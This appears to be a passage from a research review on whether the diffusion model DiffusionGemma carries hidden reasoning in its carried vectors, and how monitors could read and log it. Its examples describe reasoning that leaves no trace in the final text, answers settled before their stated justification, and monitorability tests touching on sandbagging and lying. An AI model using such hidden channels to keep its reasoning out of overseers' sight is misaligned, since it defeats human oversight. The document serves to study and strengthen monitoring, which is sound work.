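Other researchers later repeated the experiment and concluded that the top token alone is nearly enough. They describe DeepMind's original result as a significant drop in performance under top-$k$ truncation, but that is true only of the tightest settings. DeepMind found no loss at eight tokens, and wrote in a chart caption that keeping only the few most probable tokens caused no significant harm. Its results had therefore already suggested that the model doesn't need its full vectors, and the replication helps explain the losses below eight tokens.

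In the replication, the restricted model often repeated the same token over and over and never reached an answer. The researchers then made the sampler more cautious:

| Setting | Default sampler | Gentler sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum steps per canvas | 48 | 96 |
| Temperature, from first step to last | 0.8 to 0.4 | 1.0 to 0.5 |
| Entropy bound | 0.1 | 0.02 |

All three changes made the loops less common, and together they largely restored performance with the top token alone. The lower entropy bound makes the sampler accept fewer tokens at a time. If five positions have entropies of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.4 and 1.2, the default bound accepts four of them and the lower one accepts two.

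The researchers conclude that the losses came mostly from the sampler and that the model doesn't need the rest of the distribution for these problems. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* supports this conclusion. It describes similar loops at 48 steps before the model's reinforcement learning stage, even with its full vectors. Once the model started repeating itself, its predictions became very confident, which triggered early stopping. Loops can therefore mean that a model is taking larger steps than it can handle, even when no information is missing from the channel.

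However, those steps could also be too large because information is missing. With only the top token, the network has less information about the alternatives and may need more passes to settle the same canvas. The gentler sampler allows those passes. If so, the full distribution helps at 48 steps, and at 96 steps the model can make up for its absence with additional passes over the visible tokens. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and both could be partly right.

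The comparison also depends on whether the unrestricted model was run with the gentler sampler. The replication includes an untruncated condition, but the researchers don't state which sampler settings they used for it. Suppose the full vectors score 70% with the default sampler and 74% with the gentler one, while the top token alone scores 50% and 70%. If the restricted model's 70% is compared with the default baseline, the restriction seems to have no effect, but it lowers the score by four points when both models use the gentler sampler. A complete comparison needs both models tested with both samplers.

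Some evidence suggests that the missing baseline wouldn't change much. In the technical report, the released model improves steadily up to 48 steps and gains little beyond that. But Google DeepMind ran that test at a constant temperature of 1 and without early stopping, so it provides little evidence about the combined effect of the three changes.

### Extra passes can hide a loss

DiffusionGemma normally stops when its predictions settle, so a restricted model can use more passes and still reach the same accuracy. The effect of the restriction then shows up only in the number of passes. Shen, Ku and colleagues (2026) measured this in *One Block Ahead* while looking for a faster way to run the model.

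DiffusionGemma usually finishes one canvas before it starts the next. One Block Ahead denoises the next canvas alongside the current one. When the current canvas is finished, the next one takes its place and keeps its progress. Shen and colleagues varied what it keeps and estimated how many later passes each early pass saves. Accuracy is an average over ten benchmarks.

| What the next canvas keeps from its head start | Later passes saved per early pass | Accuracy |
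|---|---|---|
| No head start | 0 | 84.07% |
| Tokens, with self-conditioning off during the head start | 0.02 | 84.11% |
| Tokens, with self-conditioning on during the head start | 0.25 | 83.55% |
| Carried vectors | 0.32 | 83.93% |
| Carried vectors, with no tokens accepted during the head start | 0.32 | 84.95% |
| Tokens and carried vectors | 0.41 | 82.69% |
| Tokens, carried vectors and position in the temperature schedule | 0.54 | 82.70% |

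With self-conditioning off, the canvas still needed about as many passes after the early ones as a canvas that started from noise. Accuracy was the same as in a normal run, so measuring accuracy alone would not have shown that the vectors make a difference.

The version that accepted no tokens is more relevant to hidden computation, because the sampler filled the canvas with new random tokens after each early pass, leaving only the carried vectors to preserve progress. Each early pass still saved about a third of a later one, the same as when the sampler could accept tokens. The model can therefore make useful progress even when the canvas contains only random tokens.

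This still falls short of a long chain of reasoning. The last early pass can read a nearly finished previous canvas, so it may have provided most of the benefit. The estimate assumes that every early pass saves the same amount, but Shen and colleagues didn't test this on individual canvases.

One Block Ahead also allows a longer hidden chain. In DiffusionGemma's published procedure, the chain ends with each canvas. With the head start, the next canvas attends to the current one while both have carried vectors, and it keeps its own vectors when the current canvas is finished. Hidden information can therefore pass from canvas to canvas through the whole answer. With 20 canvases of 10 passes each, the chain could be 200 passes long. The method raised generation speed by 16.3% on average and lowered accuracy by only 1.37 points, so operators have a reason to use it. They can do so without changing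 the model's weights, so a depth calculation based on the published procedure would miss the longer chain.

### Cases where the vectors do the work

Restriction tests show what a model can do without. To find out what it uses, researchers can change one item in the channel and observe the effect. The researchers who tested the top token also tried this with a puzzle in which DiffusionGemma had to pick a letter between A and W and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. The model usually picked G and wrote J.

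They paused the run partway through and added probability to another letter at the first position, while keeping G as the most probable letter. In one run they added probability to H, and one step later the model's answer at the second position changed from J, which is three places after G, to K, which is three places after H. Across the different letters they tried, probability at the second position rose mainly for the letter three places after the added one, and J became less likely. The top-token restriction would have erased the added probability on H, so it removes information that the model can use.

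The researchers then injected several letters at once. The matching answers all responded together more often than chance would explain, so the model can work on several candidates in parallel. This may be possible because the network represents letters as points on a circle. Moving three places forward would then be a rotation by 3/26 of a turn, which acts on a mixture of letters the same way as on each letter alone. The researchers found no significant effect when they replaced the shift with multiplication or an absolute value, and they couldn't easily find other tasks where parallel computation worked. The ability may be limited to operations that a nearly linear computation can perform on a mixture.

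The researchers injected the letters themselves, so this experiment doesn't show whether the model uses second-ranked candidates without intervention. It also shows only one computation, from an unwritten H to a K. The puzzle could test for a chain of computations by also asking for a third letter, three places after the second. The K would have to stay unwritten and lead to an N at a later step, and removing the K before that step would have to prevent the N.

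To look for unprompted use of the carried information, the researchers asked the model for a sentence that reads the same forwards and backwards, word by word. For the first few steps, the canvas contained "All leaves fall when leaves fall all," while the probability of "All for one and one for all" rose from almost zero until that sentence replaced the first. When the researchers removed the second sentence's probability from a certain step onwards, it did not replace the first.

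The first sentence isn't a palindrome, because reversing its words gives "all fall leaves when fall leaves all", but the second is. The rising candidate therefore corrected a mistake, so the distribution could affect a score here as well as the choice of wording.

To isolate the channel, this experiment must apply the removal only to the carried vectors. If the removal also applies to the probabilities from which the sampler draws tokens, the second sentence can't appear on the canvas whether or not the model needs its vectors. The takeover could also happen without a long hidden computation, if each pass slightly strengthens the better candidate.

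The letter puzzle and the palindrome show that the model can use more than its top token. They don't show how often it does so in ordinary use, because the researchers found the palindrome by searching for a task of this kind.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Restricting the vector can disrupt a run for reasons unrelated to hidden reasoning. If the top token has a probability of 0.5, keeping it there and spreading the other half over the vocabulary gives a mixture that rarely or never appeared in training. Raising the probability to 1 gives a more familiar vector, but it represents an uncertain prediction as certain.

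Several controls can help separate disruption from lost information:

- Compare different ways of handling the discarded probability. If the loss depends heavily on the method, much of it is probably disruption.
- Add a random change to the full vectors that is as large as the change the restriction makes. If this does as much harm, the loss may have little to do with the tokens that the restriction removed.
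- Recompute the vectors from the current canvas, so that the network gets a familiar input without any history.
- Apply a restriction so mild that it should change nothing, such as keeping the top 10,000 tokens. A loss here points to a fault in the code.

The network has seen zeros in training, but zeroing the carried signal makes its predictions less certain. The sampler then accepts fewer tokens per step and may reach the 48-step limit before the canvas has settled. Raising the limit in both the normal and the zeroed runs shows whether the model lacked information or only needed more steps. Either way, the results should include the number of passes and the share of answers that end in a loop.

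### Averages and rare tasks

A benchmark average can stay almost the same even if a few tasks depend completely on the channel. If 2% of the questions need it, and the restriction lowers accuracy on those from 80% to 30%, the overall score falls by one point. That drop is easy to mistake for noise, even though those few questions matter most to someone worried about hidden reasoning.

Averaging over benchmarks of different sizes adds another distortion. Shen and colleagues weight their ten benchmarks equally, although the two AIME sets have 30 questions each and the MMLU set has 1,000. In a single run, one MMLU question changes the overall average by 0.01 points and one AIME question changes it by 0.33, so a one-point difference could come from three AIME questions.

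Tasks that are most likely to need the channel make better tests, and the toy doubling task is a good model for them. Each step depends on the one before, the answer fits on one canvas, and the instructions forbid writing down intermediate results. Restricting the channel should then do more harm as the chain gets longer. If it harms two doublings and ten doublings equally, the damage probably comes from something other than a broken chain.

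One can also search ordinary prompts for cases where the restriction changes the answer. This will also find many prompts where the restricted run did worse only by chance, so each candidate needs new runs with different seeds before it counts as a real case.

### How many questions a comparison takes

Small samples can easily miss a real difference. The version of GPQA that Shen and colleagues used has 198 questions. At DiffusionGemma's reported accuracy of about 73%, a single run has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points, and the difference between two independent runs has a 95% margin of error of almost nine points. Equal scores on GPQA alone would therefore not rule out a substantial loss in accuracy.

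Suppose the restriction lowers true accuracy from 70% to 68%. If the normal and the restricted model answer separate sets of questions, the number needed in each set is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.68 \times 0.32)}{(0.70 - 0.68)^2} \approx 8{,}400$$

With this many questions, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall of one point, from 70% to 69%, takes about 33,000 questions per set. But if the tester has already identified the tasks that fall from 80% to 30%, the same formula gives about a dozen of them per set, though it is only a rough guide for such small numbers.

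Pairing reduces the number of questions, because the same question goes to both versions of the model. What matters then is the share $d$ of questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. To detect a two-point fall, the test needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(d - 0.02^2)}{0.02^2}$$

With paired results, detecting a two-point fall takes about 2,000 questions if the two versions disagree on 10% of them. If their results are unrelated, they disagree on about 43%, and it takes 8,400 questions, the same number as without pairing. The ten benchmarks of Shen and colleagues contain 4,736 questions, enough to detect a two-point fall if the versions disagree on less than about 24% of them.

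Matching the random seeds reduces the disagreement only partly. Shen and colleagues note that even a rounding difference can change which tokens the sampler accepts, after which two runs with the same seed diverge. It is therefore worth running the unrestricted model twice with different seeds to measure how often its own answers differ. Averaging several runs per question also reduces this noise, but it doesn't make up for having too few kinds of question.

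A result of no difference should come with its margin of error, because "no significant difference" could mean only that the test was too small. Readers can use and check a claim such as "The restriction lowers scores by at most two points on these tasks."

### Swapping in vectors from another run

The restrictions so far all remove information, while a swap replaces it with the same kind of information from another run. The tester pauses two runs at the same step, keeps the first run's canvas, and replaces its carried vectors with the second run's. If the first run then produces the second run's answer, the vectors determined the answer.

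The toy doubling task shows what to look for. The first run starts from 7 and should go through 4 and 8 to reach 6. The second starts from 1 and should go through 2 and 4 to reach 8. Both hide their intermediate digits. After two steps, the tester gives the first run the vectors of the second and lets the network make one more pass:

| Final digit in the first run | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| 8 | The network doubled the hidden 4 from the second run |
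| 4 | The network ignored the vectors and doubled the 7 on the canvas |
| 6 | The first run's own result survived somewhere other than the swapped vectors |
| Anything else | The mismatch disrupted the network |

An 8 would be strong evidence of a hidden chain, provided the second run's vectors held only its current digit. If they already contained the final 8, the network might just have copied it. The tester can check this by also swapping after the first step, when the hidden digit is 2 and one more pass should give 4. A network that ignored the vectors would also give 4, so this check needs a different pair of starting digits. If the second run starts with 3, the hidden digit after one step is 6, and one more pass should give 2.

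Swapped vectors are individually normal, but they don't match the canvas they are paired with, whereas in training they always did. Swapping between two runs of the same prompt with different seeds measures the damage from this mismatch, because the correct answer is the same in both. In DiffusionGemma, swapping early in a run also reduces the mismatch, since most of the canvas is still random and the vectors have less to conflict with. When the swap is between different prompts, the prompts should have the same layout so that each vector moves to a position with the same role.

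## Reading the carried state and using it for monitoring

Restriction tests and swaps show whether a model depends on its carried vectors, but not what the vectors contain. A monitor (a person or a second model that checks outputs for signs of misbehaviour) needs the contents in words. With logit feedback, the words are easy to get because the network computes a probability for every token before it averages the embeddings, but it is harder to establish that the words mean what they seem to mean.

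### From a distribution to a list of tokens

One can read a step of DiffusionGemma by taking the temperature-adjusted probabilities at each position and keeping the tokens above some threshold. This works best before the model turns the probabilities into soft embeddings, because that conversion can lose information. If only the resulting vector is available, one can try the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to an internal vector and lists the tokens with the highest scores.

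Engels and colleagues extracted tokens in this way for 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They used two filters: one kept the eight most probable tokens, and the other kept every token with a probability above 0.03. They chose these settings because they were the strictest that had left benchmark scores intact. Each prompt produced up to four canvases, and each canvas ran for all 48 steps without early stopping. They then compared each extracted token with the finished text, checked five categories in order, and assigned the token to the first that fit.

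Suppose the finished text reads "The answer is 8 because 400 itself doesn't count", and consider the candidates at the position where the 8 ends up:

| Candidate | Category | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Final token | Matches the finished text at this position |
| because | Adjacent token | Matches the finished text up to 10 positions away |
| 9 | Similar to final | Has an embedding close to that of the final token here |
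| since | Similar to adjacent | Has an embedding close to that of a final token nearby |
| violin | Other | Fits none of these |

"Close" means among the 50 nearest neighbours in the embedding matrix of Gemma 4 31B. With the 0.03 threshold, more than 85% of the tokens fell into one of the first four categories even at the earliest steps. (One chart caption gives the threshold as 0.3, but the text and the truncation test use 0.03.) With the top-eight filter, many tokens fell into "Other", especially late in the run. By then the model often gives one token nearly all the probability, and the other seven are close to arbitrary. Engels and colleagues still count the "Other" tokens as a concern for monitoring, because they can't rule out that these tokens convey reasoning.

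The early steps deserve the most weight because a normal run stops after 12 to 16 steps, so users' runs rarely reach most of the 48 steps in this study. The 85% is a share of extracted tokens, not of positions. A position where nothing exceeds 0.03 contributes no tokens, although it still passes a vector to the next step. Such positions are probably most common in the early steps.

### Why resemblance is only a proxy

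A random token would seldom fit any of the categories. They cover the final tokens at the position itself and at ten neighbours on each side, plus 50 similar tokens for each of those 21, so at most 1,071 of the 262,144 tokens in the vocabulary (0.4%) can match. But common tokens such as a comma or "the" would match almost anywhere. Comparing the extracted tokens with the finished text of an unrelated prompt would show how many matches come from common tokens alone.

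A more serious problem is that the categories describe what a token resembles, not how the model uses it. In the toy doubling task, a model might hold a hidden 4 and then a hidden 8 before writing 6. Digits probably have similar embeddings, so both would count as "similar to final", and a chain of arithmetic would look like two harmless guesses. A model could also use an ordinary word as a code. The opposite error is possible too, since a readable word from an abandoned draft may be classed as "Other".

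The study is good evidence that most of what DiffusionGemma carries on ordinary chat prompts is predictions of its next draft, but weaker evidence that a person reading those predictions would notice hidden reasoning. Finding out what a token does requires an intervention like the one in the letter puzzle.

### What the predictions show during a run

Engels and colleagues also followed individual runs, using a viewer that displays the leading candidates at every position and step. One of the first things the model settles is the length of its answer. Asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, it was almost certain after a single step that everything beyond position 55 would be padding, and the answer came to 50 tokens. If $p_i$ is the predicted probability that position $i$ holds padding, the expected length is

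$$\mathbb{E}[\text{length}] = \sum_i (1 - p_i)$$

If fifty positions had $p_i = 0$, five had 0.5 and the rest had 1, the estimated length would be 52.5. When the researchers varied the number of sentences they asked for, this estimate tracked the true length after one step and was almost perfect by the third.

A word can also become likely before its position is fixed. When the model was asked for a function that checks balanced brackets, the word "bracket" had some probability at many neighbouring positions in the function's description before it settled. Engels and colleagues call this token smearing. They saw none when the model continued a Collatz sequence, in which each number depends on the one before, so the model had no later numbers to place in advance.

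Whole sentences can overlap in the same way. The researchers asked the model to say how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and then give its reasoning. At step 3, the predictions were a roughly equal mixture of two versions of the text, one with a single-digit answer and one with a two-digit answer, most likely 12. The extra digit shifted every later word one position along in the two-digit version. By step 4, the model had settled on a single digit, 9. Over the next three steps, it filled in the square roots of the endpoints and changed the 9 to an 8 with much higher confidence.

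Engels and colleagues call the 9 incorrect, but it is correct if "between" includes 400. The squares of 20 to 28 make nine with 400 and eight without it, so the model may have stopped counting 400 rather than corrected a miscount. Either way, an earlier token changed because of later ones, which can't happen in a model that writes from left to right. In some runs, though, the model locked in an early answer and the words around it before the reasoning had settled, often when a different answer would have shifted the rest of the text.

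They found overlapping sequences that differed in spacing, but no convincing case of two sequences with different meanings. The competing palindromes described earlier may be such a case.

In code, the model often writes the function's name and main loop first, then fills in the variables and comments above the loop.

The most important example for monitoring is a number sequence in which each term is the sum of earlier ones, as in the Fibonacci sequence. A 3 in the units place must be written as "Gold", so 5, 8, 13, 21 becomes 5, 8, 1Gold, 21. The model needs the 13 to work out the 21, but must not leave it in the answer. In its successful runs, DiffusionGemma often predicted the 3, used it for the later terms, and replaced it with "Gold" once those terms had settled. Someone who read only the final text would not see the 3 that the later terms depended on. In other runs, "Gold" ranked second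 or third among the candidates but never replaced the 3.

### Revisions on the canvas and information in the vector

None of these examples proves that the carried vector caused the patterns they show. The viewer displays predictions, and any diffusion model that predicts all positions at once can spread its prediction of a word over several of them. Self-conditioning also passes that spread to the next step.

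The interpretation of the "Gold" and square-number examples depends on whether the sampler had accepted the digit. If it had, the 3 was on the canvas while the model computed the later terms, and the saved canvases contain the missing step. A token-only sampler that can replace its tokens could also use a temporary 3 this way, but LLaDA could not, because a visible 3 would stay. If the sampler had rejected the 3, the canvas held a random token there and only the vector contained the digit, unless the network worked it out again from the preceding terms. A log of the sampler's decisions would distinguish these cases, and repeating the task with the vectors set to zero would show whether the model can complete it using the canvas alone.

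Visible revisions are common. In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) recorded DiffusionGemma's sampler over 600 runs on six kinds of task. In 380 of them, the sampler reopened at least one position it had accepted. It did so 4,524 times in total, an average of 7.5 per run but a median of only 2, so a minority of runs account for most of the reopenings. The paper calls a reopened position "masked", whereas DeepMind describes the sampler as filling it with a random token.

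The same recordings show that the order of the text is at best a partial guide to the order in which the sampler accepted tokens. On a scale where 1 means strictly left to right and 0 means no relation to position, the order of acceptance scored between 0.43 and 0.60 for most tasks and about zero for structured data in the JSON format. On mathematics, code and open-ended prompts, the sampler accepted roughly 13 to 26 tokens at a time. If a conclusion and its premise arrive in the same step, the log can't show which came first.

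### Answers that settle before their reasoning

A diffusion model can generate its answer before its chain of thought, even when the answer appears at the end of the text. Readers therefore can't assume, as they normally would, that the reasoning led to the answer.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, tracked LLaDA's top predictions on GSM8K. Among the problems it eventually got right, the correct answer had appeared as its top prediction by the halfway point in 24.2% of cases with confidence-based remasking and 97.2% with random remasking. The confidence-based runs also filled blocks of 32 tokens from left to right, which delays anything at the end of the text, while the random runs treated all 256 positions as one block. Both figures count the first time the right answer appeared, even if the prediction later changed, and both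 leave out the problems on which an early answer was wrong.

In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) looked instead at when tokens became permanent, which in LLaDA and Dream is when they become visible. They call a response answer-first if the answer became permanent before the median token of the reasoning that precedes it in the text. On 1,069 GSM8K questions, 15.9% of LLaDA's responses were answer-first. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the share to 24.5%.

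On the harder MATH-500 problems, the result depended heavily on the model and the length of the canvas. This is the share of the reasoning that became permanent only after the answer:

| Canvas length | LLaDA | LLaDA 1.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 80% | 84% | 2% |
| 512 | 77% | 80% | 2% |
| 1,024 | 2% | 6% | 1% |

An early answer may be the result of calculation rather than a guess. Yeom and colleagues point out that their log records when tokens became visible, not when the network finished a calculation. With 512 positions, LLaDA's answer typically became permanent after about 117 passes, 23% of the way through the run, when around a fifth of the canvas already held reasoning. Any calculation longer than one pass had to go through those tokens. A model with self-conditioning could also have used the vectors it carries between passes, so its early answers are harder to explain.

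Delaying the answer seems to improve accuracy. The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions with a reserved slot for the answer and prevented them from filling it until about halfway through the run. Accuracy was 2.5 points higher for LLaDA, 2.2 for LLaDA 1.5 and 13.9 for Dream than when the researchers instead held back a reasoning token that would have settled equally early. These gains may not carry over to ordinary use, because the reserved slot made the models answer much sooner than they do in free text.

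*Thinking Out of Order* (2026) is more reassuring. It reports that masked diffusion models stay accurate when a prompt asks for the answer first, because the sampler delays filling in low-confidence tokens and answers tend to have low confidence until the reasoning has stabilised. It also identifies cases where this protection weakens. The two findings are consistent if when the answer settles depends on how hard the problem is for the model.

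An experiment on DiffusionGemma supports that reading. The researchers who had tested the top token replaced part of the reasoning with random tokens at every step and counted how often the answer changed. Answers to harder problems tended to depend more on the reasoning, and those answers settled later. Where the answer hardly depended on the reasoning, it settled first and the model filled in an explanation afterwards. The problem set was small and the relationship is a correlation, but a monitor can use it as a warning sign that when an answer settles long before the text meant to support it, the model may have written that text to justify the answer afterwards.

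### The comparison with Gemma 4

Monitorability is the practical test, since it asks whether an observer can infer how a model behaved from what it wrote. Engels and colleagues ran DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 through the open-source part of a test suite that Guan and colleagues published in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). It contains three types of test:

- Intervention tests change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. If the hint changes the model's answers, the monitor has to detect its influence from the response.
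- Process tests use problems that can only be solved in certain ways, such as with a particular theorem. The monitor has to find evidence of one of them.
- Outcome-property tests use situations where the result gives the behaviour away. If a coding task is impossible but the model's code passes the tests, the model must have cheated, and the monitor looks for signs of this in the text.

The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of clean cases it clears. Catching 80% and clearing 70% gives 0.56, while a monitor that flags everything scores zero. The two models had similar scores.

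The comparison covers only six of the suite's 12 datasets. Engels and colleagues left out five intervention sets because at least one model barely reacted to the change in the prompt, and the only outcome-property set because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on it. These exclusions were reasonable, since there was nothing for a monitor to detect, but they removed the tests of whether a model deliberately fails questions about dangerous knowledge and whether it lies about having seen a missing image. The remaining sets are hints, one test of flattery and two tests about theorems.

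DiffusionGemma also wrote less reasoning than Gemma on every test. Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so Engels and colleagues expect this to have lowered DiffusionGemma's scores. On that view, equal scores are a good result. But DiffusionGemma may have written less because it did part of its reasoning during the denoising steps instead of in the text, which would make that reasoning harder to monitor. The comparison can't distinguish this from a terser style.

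The truncation tests also had the main limitation, because the responses ran over many canvases joined only by finished tokens. At that scale DiffusionGemma behaves much like an autoregressive model, so the tests provide little evidence about what a monitor would miss within one canvas, where the "Gold" example took place. Engels and colleagues list tests with fewer than 256 tokens of reasoning as an open problem, and note that this problem will matter more if future canvases are larger.

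### Whether existing tools still work inside the network

Monitors can also examine a model's activations. DiffusionGemma started as Gemma 4, so the researchers who tested the top token tried three tools built for Gemma 4 on it. They found that the tools work fairly well.

A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept, such as clickbait, from a model's activations. Probes for 56 concepts, trained on Gemma, largely kept their accuracy on DiffusionGemma, even though the two models' activations grow less alike in deeper layers. Probes trained directly on DiffusionGemma did slightly better still when the model's attention ran in both directions, but the model's extra training could also explain the improvement.

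Steering adds a vector to the activations to push the output towards a concept. The researchers derived directions for 11 concepts from Gemma and added them to DiffusionGemma. A judge who didn't know which text was which could usually pick out the text steered towards the concept.

The Jacobian lens estimates an activation's effect on later output, averaged over ordinary text, and gives the result as a list of tokens. It often found the expected intermediate idea in both models, such as a rhyme one line before the model wrote it. In DiffusionGemma, it sometimes found a number at a position before the one where it appears. The Jacobian lens may help where the plain logit lens doesn't, since Engels and colleagues struggled to get useful readings from the latter on the layers inside a denoising step.

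These results may not extend to a diffusion model trained from scratch. They also concern activations within a pass, so finding a concept there does not show that it came from an earlier step. Some uses don't require knowing where the concept came from. *$D^2$-Monitor* (2026) trains linear probes on hidden states from across the denoising steps to recognise unsafe prompts. Such a probe works whether or not the intermediate tokens are readable, but it detects only what it was trained to detect.

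### What to log and what it costs

For a model with logit feedback, a useful log would contain the following for each canvas:

1. The prompt, the random seed, the sampler settings and the software version.
2. The canvas after every step, with the sampler's decision to accept or reject each position.
3. The most probable token at every position and step, with its probability after the temperature adjustment.
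4. Any other token above 0.03, and the total probability of everything left out.
5. The entropy at each position, and the step at which the answer last changed.

Entropy is easy to save and sometimes predicts whether an answer is correct. On GSM8K, Asaria and colleagues found that DiffusionGemma was right in all of the most confident third of runs and in 62% of the least confident third. On short factual questions, confidence didn't predict accuracy.

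Item 3 alone gives 256 entries per step, or 3,072 to 4,096 for a canvas of 12 to 16 steps. Storage is not a problem, since 4,096 entries at five bytes each take up about 20 kilobytes. But to read the log, a monitor that normally reads 256 tokens would have to read 12 to 16 times as many, and a typical GPQA answer would grow from about 5,600 tokens to between 68,000 and 90,000. Engels and colleagues expect this to make monitoring much more expensive, though they have not deployed such a monitor.

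Recording a token only when it changes would make the log much shorter. If the top prediction at each position changes three times, a canvas needs 1,024 entries. Engels and colleagues also suggest filtering out tokens that resemble the final text, which would shorten the log further but could delete a working digit like the ones in the doubling task. It would be safer to give the monitor the filtered log and keep the complete one for cases that look suspicious. It is still unknown whether intermediate tokens improve a monitor's judgement at all. They might even make a diffusion model easier to monitor than an autoregressive one, whose alternative tokens are lost unless someone saves its probabilities too.

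### Vectors that don't stand for tokens

This log is much less informative for designs whose carried state isn't a mixture of tokens. With Loopholing and Relay, an operator can list the tokens that the hidden vector predicts, but the log would miss anything else the model stored in the vector. MetaState's memory predicts no tokens. The linear scorer that found unwritten numbers in that memory worked because the researchers already knew which numbers to look for.

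Some methods have worked on other models that reason in vectors. Engels and colleagues cite successful uses of the logit lens on CODI, an autoregressive model trained to compress its chain of thought into continuous vectors, and experiments in which replacing those vectors changed the model's behaviour as expected. They propose several more tools for diffusion models:

- The tuned lens adds a small trained conversion for each layer before applying the output layer, which can help when a vector isn't yet in the form that the output layer expects.
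- A patchscope inserts the vector into a separate run of a model and has the model put its content into words. It may suit DiffusionGemma, which has learned to take vectors as input.
- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into a written description and then tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

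A poor reconstruction means the autoencoder's description left something out, but a good one is less conclusive, because the wording could carry information that a reader doesn't notice. A fluent description from any of these tools can be wrong. If a tool decodes an 8 from a vector, the way to confirm it is to change the vector until the tool decodes a 5 and see whether the model continues from 5.
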